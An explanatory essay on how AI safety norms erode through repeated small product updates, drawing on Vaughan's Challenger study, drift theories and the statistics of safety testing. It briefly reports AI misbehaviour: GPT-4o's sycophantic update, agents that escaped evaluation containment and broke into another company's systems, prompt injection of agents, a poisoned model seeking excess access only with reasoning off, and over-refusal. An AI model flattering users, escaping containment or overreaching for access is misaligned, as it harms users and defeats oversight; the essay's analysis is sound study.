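# Gradual erosion of safety norms in companies that keep updating AI products

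## How AI products are updated, and what it means for a safety norm to erode

Companies that run AI chatbots revise them every few weeks, and sometimes every few days. Most revisions are small, such as adjusting the tone of the answers, loosening a rule about content, or removing a warning that users found tiresome. A safety norm is a written rule or settled practice that limits what a product may do or when the company may release it. Such norms erode gradually when many small revisions together weaken a company's safeguards further than anyone there would have agreed to in one go. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, coined the usual term for one such process, "normalization of deviance."

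Medical disclaimers, in which a chatbot states that it is an AI and not a doctor, are one example. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models from several companies the same 500 mammograms, asked "What does my mammogram mean?" and counted the answers that included a disclaimer. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, included one in 34% of its answers. OpenAI released several versions of its successor, GPT-4o, under the same name. The May 2024 version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of answers, the August version in 1.7%, and the November version in none.

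Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer unless the answer also stated the model's own limits, so the November version may still have sent many people to a doctor. But the disclaimer had disappeared within six months, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish which design change was responsible, because developers do not publish how these features work. Someone at OpenAI may have asked for fewer disclaimers, or training that favoured fluent, confident answers may have removed them as an unintended side effect.

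In February 2025, OpenAI openly removed messages in ChatGPT that told users when their content might break its terms, as Bangladesh Pratidin reported in *OpenAI removes warning messages in ChatGPT* (2025). Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on model behaviour, wrote that the aim was to cut "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", and the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, was "excited" to be rid of unnecessary warnings. Whether or not one agrees with the decision, it has a date, a stated reason and people who will answer for it, whereas no one is known to have decided to remove the mammogram disclaimer.

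### Where a company can change a chatbot

A chatbot is built in layers, and a company can change its behaviour at several of them. The deepest layer is the model. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. In post-training, staff choose example answers for the model to imitate and set reward signals, which are scores that steer it towards some kinds of answer and away from others. Research teams usually control this layer. Changes to it take time, and their effects are hard to predict because one adjustment can also alter answers on subjects nobody meant to change.

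The system prompt is much quicker to change. It is a set of plain-language instructions that the company places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user, and product or model-behaviour staff can rewrite it in an evening. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff responded when an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025. They edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the problem, then began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

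Separate programs called filters scan requests to the model and its answers, and block some of them. Safety engineers tend to manage these filters, and can make one stricter or laxer by changing one threshold. Product managers control the default settings and features around the conversation, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier chats. The warnings that Turley's team removed were part of this layer.

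Finally, lawyers and policy staff write the usage policy, which binds users but has no direct effect on the model. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021. The company says it revises its rules to keep them from being "overly restrictive" and to protect users better, so it expects both to loosen and to tighten them.

This division of labour varies by company, and outsiders see only part of it. It matters because a single safeguard can depend on several layers with different owners. A disclaimer on answers about mammograms might disappear because a new reward signal penalised long answers, or because someone added a request for brevity to the system prompt, even if neither change was made with mammograms in mind. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no one person can keep in mind all the behaviours, the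 training process and the consequences, so it uses many reviewers from different departments.

### The Model Spec and the safety framework

Two kinds of document govern these layers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. It contains a few hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override, and a larger number of defaults that they can. A hard rule covers requests for help with a bomb, for example. Users can override the default against abuse, so the model should generally go along when a user asks to be insulted in fun. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

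Revisions can be minor. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 revision clarified the principles for conversations with teenagers, removed outdated guidance, added a section on capabilities and limits, and made some small edits. OpenAI no longer promises a blog post for every revision, but it keeps successive versions public, so anyone can compare them.

A safety framework deals with rarer and much larger dangers. It is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Most of the policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.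 Nine of the twelve set conditions under which the company would halt a release, and all twelve allow for the policy to be revised.

More senior people control these frameworks than control a system prompt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, and OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions to it. The company commits to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, but no comparable procedure governs the sentence about not being a doctor.

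### One update, from candidate to release

OpenAI described its update cycle in detail in May 2025. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each combined many minor adjustments that staff had tested separately.

An update starts with post-training, in which staff train a base model on good example answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. Their relative weights matter as much as which signals are included, because adding a signal reduces the influence of the existing ones even if nobody changes them.

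The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that staff run without real users. These evaluations measure skill at mathematics and coding, quality of conversation, and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate to see whether anything feels wrong, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". For the most capable models and risky new features, the company adds red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

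Some of the safety tests are launch-blocking evaluations, which a version must pass before release. In spring 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. The choice of which tests can block a launch is itself a safety norm, and perhaps the most consequential one in the cycle, because a behaviour that no blocking test covers can disappear from a version that passes every blocking test.

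The company then runs an A/B test. It gives the candidate to a small share of users, keeps the rest on the live version, and compares how often each group clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they prefer side by side, and how they use the product. Because the test compares the candidate only with the live version, it can show that users like the candidate at least as well as last month's version, but not how it compares with a version from two years ago.

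Somebody then has to weigh the results and decide whether to launch. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached all users within two days. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

By November 2026 the path for the most advanced models had more stages. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* list research in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), then internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, then external deployment. Ordinary updates, by contrast, can be small and frequent. When OpenAI revised GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users it was "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In late May OpenAI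 announced another style change, to GPT-5.5 Instant, in its *Model Release Notes*. Its *Release notes* for developers list product changes on both 18 and 19 November.

Nobody could run a full risk assessment for each of these changes, and OpenAI does not plan to. Its governance framework provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at points such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether more safeguards are necessary. That is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the judgement that a change is small, and OpenAI concluded from its experience in April 2025 that no launch is small.

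### Rule, practice and behaviour

"Erosion" can mean that the written rule becomes weaker, that staff apply it less strictly, or that the product's behaviour changes. Staff might, for example, skip a test or stop enforcing a ban that is still in the written policy. A change in one of the three doesn't prove a change in the others, though people often assume it does.

In October 2025 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy, and rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, described the terms as "just a shift in liability".

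Practice can also change by itself. In November 2022, according to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began using a mix of automated and manual monitoring. The entry covers how the company looks for violations, not what counts as one. An outsider cannot tell from the text whether the new method caught more violations or fewer.

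A rule may also depend on a safeguard that is missing when people use the product in ordinary ways. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its policy classifies medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review the output. Someone who asks Claude about a lump at eleven at night has no professional available to review the answer. That person's protection comes from the behaviour of the model, which Anthropic says it trains to acknowledge its limits.

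A model's behaviour can drift away from a rule even when the rule hasn't changed. OpenAI says its models depart from the Model Spec because training lags behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. The company treats such accidents as serious bugs and fixes them by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, since the rule may have been a poor one, but it can also turn a departure from the standard into the new standard. Because OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe models zero to three months ahead of the present, detecting drift over years requires old versions of the text as well as the current one.

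### Three readings of a loosened rule

On the first reading, a loosening is normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a departure from its own earlier safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed so far. This happens without anyone deciding to be less safe. The company releases a version with fewer disclaimers, no scandal follows, and the next team starts from that version.

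In a deliberate trade-off, managers know that a change adds risk and accept it for the sake of growth, revenue or competitive position. In James O'Donnell's article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, says that dropping disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases usage. That is a plausible motive, but it comes from an outside observer rather than anyone who made the decision.

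Recalibration is when a company changes a rule because evidence showed it was too strict or badly aimed. OpenAI presented a March 2026 update this way. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, the company reported complaints from users that the previous version refused questions it could have answered safely. It said the new version would refuse less and add fewer disclaimers. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is a real fault, and it hurts people who need the information.

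The mammogram case fits all three. Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurately a model read medical images, the fewer disclaimers it gave (a correlation of −0.64). A company that was recalibrating sensibly might produce that pattern by dropping warnings as they became less necessary. A company that was chasing users or not paying attention might also produce it, because newer models are generally both more accurate and further from the old habit of adding warnings. Progress alone does not seem to make disclaimers disappear, since in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached one to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 attached none.

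These readings can all be true at once, of different people in the same company. A researcher removes an annoying warning, a manager approves the change because usage will rise, and a colleague who joins a year later has never seen the warning and doesn't miss it. To tell the readings apart, one would want to know what the people involved believed at the time, whether they had evidence that the old rule was too strict before they changed it, and whether anyone looked for harm afterwards and was prepared to reverse the change. Published policies seldom include any of this. Tests on models show what changed but not why, and staff who describe motives usually saw only their own part of the company.

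## Theories of why organisations come to accept more risk

Most of what researchers know about gradual erosion comes from organisations that suffered a disaster and then had to release their records. The best-known example is Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission found that flights had been damaging the seals for years, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued the night before against launching.

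The commission's report left the impression that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had broken their own safety rules to stay on schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she believed this at first and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she looked closely at the three most controversial alleged violations and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. She published the results in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

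### How damage to the O-rings became acceptable

Engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they inspected them afterwards. Whenever they found damage, NASA went through the same five steps. First, the damage was a sign of danger, since the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Second, NASA officially recorded it as a possible threat to the shuttle. Engineers then reviewed the evidence to work out what had caused the erosion and whether the joint would still seal. After that, NASA formally accepted the risk and launched the next shuttle.

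When NASA first accepted the risk, it set a numerical standard for tolerable erosion, and a safe flight made that standard a precedent. When more damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had last accepted rather than with the original design. If the damage was a little worse but their analysis suggested that the seal would hold, they accepted it, and it became the standard for the next flight. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

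Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) report in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* that by January 1986 engineers had seen O-ring erosion on 14 of 24 space shuttle missions, including nine of the last ten. They quote a booster manager who said after the Challenger accident that NASA had come to expect erosion, so it was "no longer considered an anomaly", and that the last launch carried "essentially the same risk" as every launch since the first damage. The engineers who objected to that launch had no test data for temperatures below about 12°C, and the forecast was around freezing. Managers told them to produce evidence that the cold was dangerous, which they could not do without tests.

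### Why Vaughan rejects the "amoral calculator"

Criminologists use the term "amoral calculator" for a manager who breaks a rule after calculating that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Vaughan found that NASA's managers did not fit this description.

The commissioners were angry, for example, that a manager had waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters before every flight in the final year. They took "waived" to mean "ignored", but at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters, and accused NASA of playing "Russian roulette". Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to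 judge whether each risk they could not remove was acceptable. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier assessments that found the O-rings safe to fly.

NASA often delayed launches, and it put off Challenger's last one three times. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, it always stopped flying to repair faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct. Pressure to keep flying affected decisions mainly when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to be withstanding it. Many chatbot risks, such as a missing disclaimer or a slightly more flattering tone, are similarly ambiguous.

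People at NASA weighed cost and schedule against safety every day. One manager told Vaughan of spending far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because a booster that sank was expensive to lose and an eroded ring cost little. Vaughan still reached a verdict of "mistake, not misconduct", because she did not find that managers had recognised the O-rings as a grave threat to the crew and chosen to fly anyway. Evidence that an AI company had a commercial motive therefore isn't enough to show that its managers knew how much danger they were accepting.

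Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most vigorously to the Challenger launch, complained to Vaughan: "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint was fair, because he and his colleagues did give a warning, and particular managers overruled them. Vaughan explains why the launch seemed reasonable to those managers, but her explanation doesn't show that they couldn't have decided otherwise.

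### Three causes

Vaughan identifies three causes, and argues that none of them would have been enough alone.

The first, which she calls the production of culture, is the way people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the O-rings were safe enough. This was easy because the evidence was often mixed. A flight with damage might be followed by a repair and several flights without any. Some of the evidence was weak, as when damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Later the damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Newcomers who found the damage alarming tended to go along with their colleagues after hearing the reasoning behind past decisions.

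The second cause is production pressure, which she calls "the culture of production". The White House and Congress had cut the shuttle's budget from the beginning, and NASA had to fly often to keep its funding. Nobody needed to order staff to take risks. One engineer told investigators that the importance of the schedule was obvious "when you see people working evenings and weekends round the clock". Engineers also learn in training to expect compromises between cost and safety, so they did not see them as departures from good practice.

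The third is structural secrecy, which explains why nobody stepped in. Everyone involved knew about the damage to the O-rings, but the division of labour hid how serious it was. Before each flight, engineers at the lowest level of review spent up to a day arguing over thick packages of charts. The top-level review covered the matter in two pages and ten minutes, leaving out the doubts and contradictory data. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

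### Drift without a decision

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes three boundaries within which an organisation works. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff can't keep up with the work; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen. Managers trying to avoid bankruptcy and staff trying to make their work easier both push the organisation towards the third boundary. People notice rising costs and exhaustion at once, but they often can't see the boundary of safe operation until they have crossed it.

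Extra safeguards can make this worse. When several protect against the same accident, removing one has no visible effect, so each department can save money on its own safeguard while relying on the others. The same problem can arise in a chatbot, whose layers have different owners. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift Rasmussen described. This is evidence that his reasoning is coherent, but not that real companies behave this way.

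Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, built on these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw that controlled part of the tail wore out. Mechanics were originally supposed to grease the screw about every 300 flight hours. The airline, with the regulator's approval, lengthened this interval in several steps to about 2,550 hours. Each extension was modest compared with the previous interval, and Dekker stresses that each successful adjustment makes the next one easier to justify.

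In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Planners had written detailed rules so that army and air force crews could operate safely in the same airspace. During three years of mostly quiet patrols, each unit adapted the rules to suit its own work, a process Snook calls practical drift. The drift did no harm until the units had to rely on each other and each assumed the others were still following the written rules.

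### Rules for display

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders such as regulators, customers and investors expect them to. Following those rules strictly would get in the way of the work, so staff do the work differently and managers avoid inspecting it too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further, arguing that an organisation facing conflicting demands may satisfy some people with what it says and others with what it does. Making a strict public promise can then make it easier to act against that promise, because the people who wanted strictness already feel heard.

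These theories describe different relationships between official rules and practice. At NASA, Vaughan found that the official standard moved and practice kept in step with it. In Snook's case of practical drift, the written rules stayed the same while practice moved away from them. Under decoupling, rule and practice may have differed from the start, and the gap can last for years without growing. A researcher who compares successive versions of an AI company's policies can therefore detect the kind of change Vaughan found, but will miss practical drift. Decoupling could even mislead the researcher, because a company may publish stricter rules while its staff become more lenient.

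Rasmussen, Dekker and Vaughan also disagree about whether "deviance" is the right word. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, explains his view that workers never follow rules to the letter. An investigator who judges by the written procedure can therefore find violations after almost any accident, including ones that workers had committed every day without harm. Rasmussen and Dekker see this kind of adaptation as an ordinary part of getting work done. Vaughan agrees that NASA's staff saw nothing deviant in what they were doing, but she keeps the word because outsiders considered it deviant, as did the staff themselves after the accident.

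### How well researchers have tested the idea

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that applied normalization of deviance to dangerous industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation and rail. They sorted the explanations into seven components:

- people getting used to risk
- production pressure
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
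- how the organisation responds to early warnings

The factors discussed varied by industry. Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers mentioned production pressure, but only three discussed people getting used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and processing industries.

Larry Heimann, one of the researchers covered in the review, argued that organisations often begin with strict standards because they fear causing an accident. When accidents stay rare, they start to worry more about unnecessary precautions and relax the standards. Other researchers found that when a shortcut does no harm, people conclude that the original rule was too conservative. Normalization of deviance can therefore feel just like recalibration to the people involved. An AI company that starts out worried about harmful answers and later concentrates on over-refusal may be making a sensible correction,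 or it may be in the early part of the cycle Heimann described.

The evidence in the review is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the studies were conceptual articles, case studies or analyses of accident reports, and few contained new data. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, a single researcher coded them all, and nobody has tested their model. The same factors turned up across industries partly because researchers who use Vaughan's concept look for the factors she described.

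Another objection is that researchers usually apply the concept after a disaster, when they know which decisions turned out badly. Many organisations relax a rule without coming to harm, but few case studies cover them. One paper in the review observes that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious safety problems. Unless researchers know how often relaxed standards lead to disaster, they cannot infer much about a company's future from the fact that it has relaxed some.

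Vaughan has a partial answer, because in 1996 she warned that NASA was again under the economic strain that had preceded the Challenger accident and that its flawed system would produce another accident. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. But she gave no date or probability, and one correct warning about an organisation she knew unusually well is weak evidence that others could correctly warn about a company they see only from outside.

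### Applying the theory to AI companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in December 2025, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as running code or changing files. Language models sometimes make mistakes, and outsiders can sometimes trick them with instructions hidden in the material the models read. Rehberger argues that companies know this and still build products that rely on the model's output. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". He argues that because most uses go well, companies become less careful or drop human checks, and temporary shortcuts become normal practice.

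The programmer Simon Willison shares this worry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post about the essay. He asks whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes an economic loss that makes headlines.

Rehberger's example differs from the O-rings because, as he points out, vendors warn users that an agent might compromise their computer. A company that sells a product with such a warning knows about the risk, so its decision could just as well be a deliberate trade-off. Rehberger also does not show that these companies ever relaxed a stricter standard of their own. The standard he applies comes from computer security, where engineers are supposed to check anything untrusted before a program acts on it.

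*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with NASA, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and Boeing, and describes four mechanisms that it argues all of them share.

The first theory is that production pressure leads organisations to accept more risk. In AI, this pressure comes from competition between a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who argue for caution now have to prove their case, as the Thiokol engineers did before the Challenger launch. Three of the four works they cite for this claim date from 2018 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and so cannot show how today's companies decide whether to release a product.

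Barkett and colleagues call the second mechanism false assurance from prior success. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound, and expects less of the next model. They add that such confidence is already misplaced, citing OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026 in which agents under evaluation escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems. Such an incident could also interrupt normalization, which relies on nothing bad having happened, but this depends largely on whether the company then tightens its standards or comes to see such incidents as normal.

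The third theory is structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in different parts of the company and know different things, and testers may report a danger without having the authority to stop a release. Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence the public statements of safety researchers who left and said their employers put products first. Those statements are relevant, but they fit a deliberate trade-off at least as well, since an executive who hears a warning and overrules it already has the information.

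The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates. While developing the aircraft, Boeing added software that pushed its nose down in rare situations. Boeing later gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and each time an assessment found the change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software. AI companies likewise write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. But independent oversight of AI never fully existed, so there was less to erode, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call it "embryonic".

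### What Barkett and colleagues concede

The most serious limit that Barkett and colleagues acknowledge in their argument is that the full evidence for normalization of deviance appears only after the failure it is supposed to predict. Until then, they write, "consistency is not proof". Researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety frameworks, as one would expect if standards were eroding, but both also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

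Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with engineering is imperfect. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has worn away, but it is often unclear whether a chatbot's odd answer is a warning sign or ordinary behaviour. AI companies also discuss their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues doubt that this awareness is enough if production pressure and weak oversight remain, but they admit that this is hard to verify. They also treat companies and governments as alike, though their incentives differ.

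### Can timing separate the three readings?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test of whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. Researchers would collect successive versions of the company's safety policies and compare the dates of the changes with outside events. If the company is learning, the revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the wording should become more permissive. Anyone can try this on the published versions, although companies do not always disclose every change.

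The test does not account for deliberate trade-offs, which also follow competitive events. Suppose a company drops a safety check two weeks after a rival launches a better model. The staff may have gradually stopped believing in the check and used the launch as an occasion to remove it. Or an executive may have been told what the check protected against and decided to drop it anyway to avoid the delay. The dates would be the same in both cases. If anything, a sudden change right after a rival's launch looks more like a deliberate decision than like the process Vaughan described, in which pressure was constant and standards slipped after uneventful flights.

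Whether a company changed a rule in response to safety information is also an unreliable sign of whether it was learning or letting its norms erode. NASA changed its view of how much O-ring erosion was tolerable after inspecting and analysing the boosters, so the original case of normalization of deviance might have counted as learning by this test. An AI company could likewise cite a year without reported harm as new evidence that a rule was too strict. Whether that is good evidence depends on how hard the company looked for harm and whether users would have noticed and reported it. More permissive wording doesn't prove erosion either, because a company should loosen a rule when it learns that the rule blocks harmless requests.

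Timing can still count against a claim of recalibration if the evidence said to justify the change appeared only afterwards. But it cannot replace evidence of what people inside the company knew and believed.

If normalization of deviance is at work, internal documents should show that people sincerely thought a change was safe and compared it with the previous version. Few of them would be able to say why the original rule existed, and a serious incident would surprise them. If the company made a deliberate trade-off, the documents should include a warning or an estimate of the added risk that reached someone with authority, and a reason for going ahead. That person might regret a later incident but could not honestly claim that nobody had foreseen it. A company that was recalibrating would loosen only the part of the rule that its evidence concerned, and would tighten other rules when the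 evidence supported doing so.

Vaughan could look for such things because the commission had made NASA hand over its records on the boosters, and more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents went to the National Archives. AI companies seldom release their internal risk assessments or the minutes of launch meetings, so outsiders mostly depend on lawsuits, leaks and former employees for evidence of what managers knew.

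## How small changes can pass every check and still add up

A company that compares each version of a chatbot only with the previous one can let its safety standards slip, as NASA did with the O-rings, and simple arithmetic shows how far they can slip.

### Comparing each version with the last

Suppose a company gives every version a safety score and releases an update if it keeps at least 98% of the previous version's score. If every update loses the full 2%, the score after 20 updates is about 67% of the original (0.98^20), even though each update met the rule. At five major updates a year, the rate at which OpenAI first updated GPT-4o, this would take four years.

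A fixed minimum score stops the decline early. If the company also requires each update to keep at least 95% of the original score, the first two updates pass, at 98% and 96%, and the third fails at 94.1%.

Assuming that every update lowers the score is pessimistic. If losses of 2% alternated with gains of 2%, the score after 20 updates would still be above 99% of the original. A moving baseline therefore allows a steady decline, but something else has to cause the loss each time. The calculation also treats each update's effect as separate, whereas OpenAI concluded in May 2025 that changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

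Drug regulators call this problem "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one approved, the drugs on sale can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing updates that were 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy and 1.25 points better on another, and the measure that got worse alternated. In a second, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the final version's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identified, under four approval rules.

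| Approval rule | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing updates with the current version let about nine through, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing them with the original version let about one through. In the second simulation, the original was so much worse than later versions that almost any update could beat it, and the software lost much of what it had gained. Comparing updates with every approved version worked well in both simulations, although Feng and colleagues found that this method approved large improvements more slowly.

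Google DeepMind uses a moving baseline for most of its content-safety results. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model card (a short public description of a model and its tests), gives most of these results only as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3 Flash. The company warns that they are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards because it has improved the tests. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* then compares that model with Gemini 3.5 Flash. An outsider cannot safely add up these changes to compare the newest model with one from two years ago. The overall results in both cards are improvements, so they don't show a decline in safety, but this way of reporting could hide one. For child safety, the company also has required launch thresholds, which are closer to a fixed minimum.

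Regulators sometimes use relative tests too. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the European Union's code can skip publishing some safety summaries for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Whether this allows safety to erode gradually depends on which reference model the companies use and whether it changes.

### What a safety test can miss

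The company also has to notice that a score has fallen. Suppose a test has 1,000 independent prompts and the current version passes about 95% of them. A different 1,000 prompts would have given a slightly different result, and the standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a formula for pass-or-fail tests that gives a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two versions, each tested on its own 1,000 prompts, is about one percentage point.

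A real fall from 95% to 94% is therefore about the size of the typical error. A standard significance test would detect it only about one time in six, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 8,200 prompts per version. If ten updates each cut the score by one point, the test would flag about one of them on average. Comparing the tenth update with the original on the same 1,000 prompts would easily reveal the total loss, because a fall from 95% to 85% is more than seven standard errors.

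Better methods reduce the noise. Miller advises testing both versions on the same prompts and comparing them answer by answer. If two versions differed on only 20 of the 1,000 prompts, 15 for the worse and five for the better, the one-point fall would be barely distinguishable from chance. If they differed on 60, a fall of the same size could easily be chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) adds that averaging several answers to each question can let researchers detect differences several times smaller. A large AI company can afford these methods, so noise is a poor excuse for missing a steady decline.

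But published safety tests often use far fewer than 1,000 prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that a test of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect a fall in a model's refusal rate only if it was at least 11 to 23 points. *Phantom Gains* (2026) had a similar problem with 50 requests, each put to the model four times. The change was about 10 points and the smallest the test could reliably detect was about 11, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether safety had eroded. An honest report of "no significant change" can therefore come from a test that would have missed a serious one.

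Kaplan recommends a null test, in which researchers test the same model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed. But even a precise test can miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model was indistinguishable from one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points more likely to give self-interested answers, such as wanting more access or resources than a task needed. Operators sometimes switch reasoning off to save time and money, so a model could pass its tests with reasoning on and then be used with it off.

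### Records without incidents

People may also relax a standard because nothing has gone wrong. Surgeons face the same temptation after a run of successful operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a rule from the statistician Hanley. If no failure has occurred in n comparable trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. At that rate, n trials would pass without a failure about 5% of the time.

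The space shuttle flew 24 missions without losing a vehicle before the Challenger disaster. If we treat those flights as comparable trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the loss rate at 3/24, or 12.5%. The rule is meant for more than 30 trials, but an exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the record was compatible with losing up to about 12% of flights.

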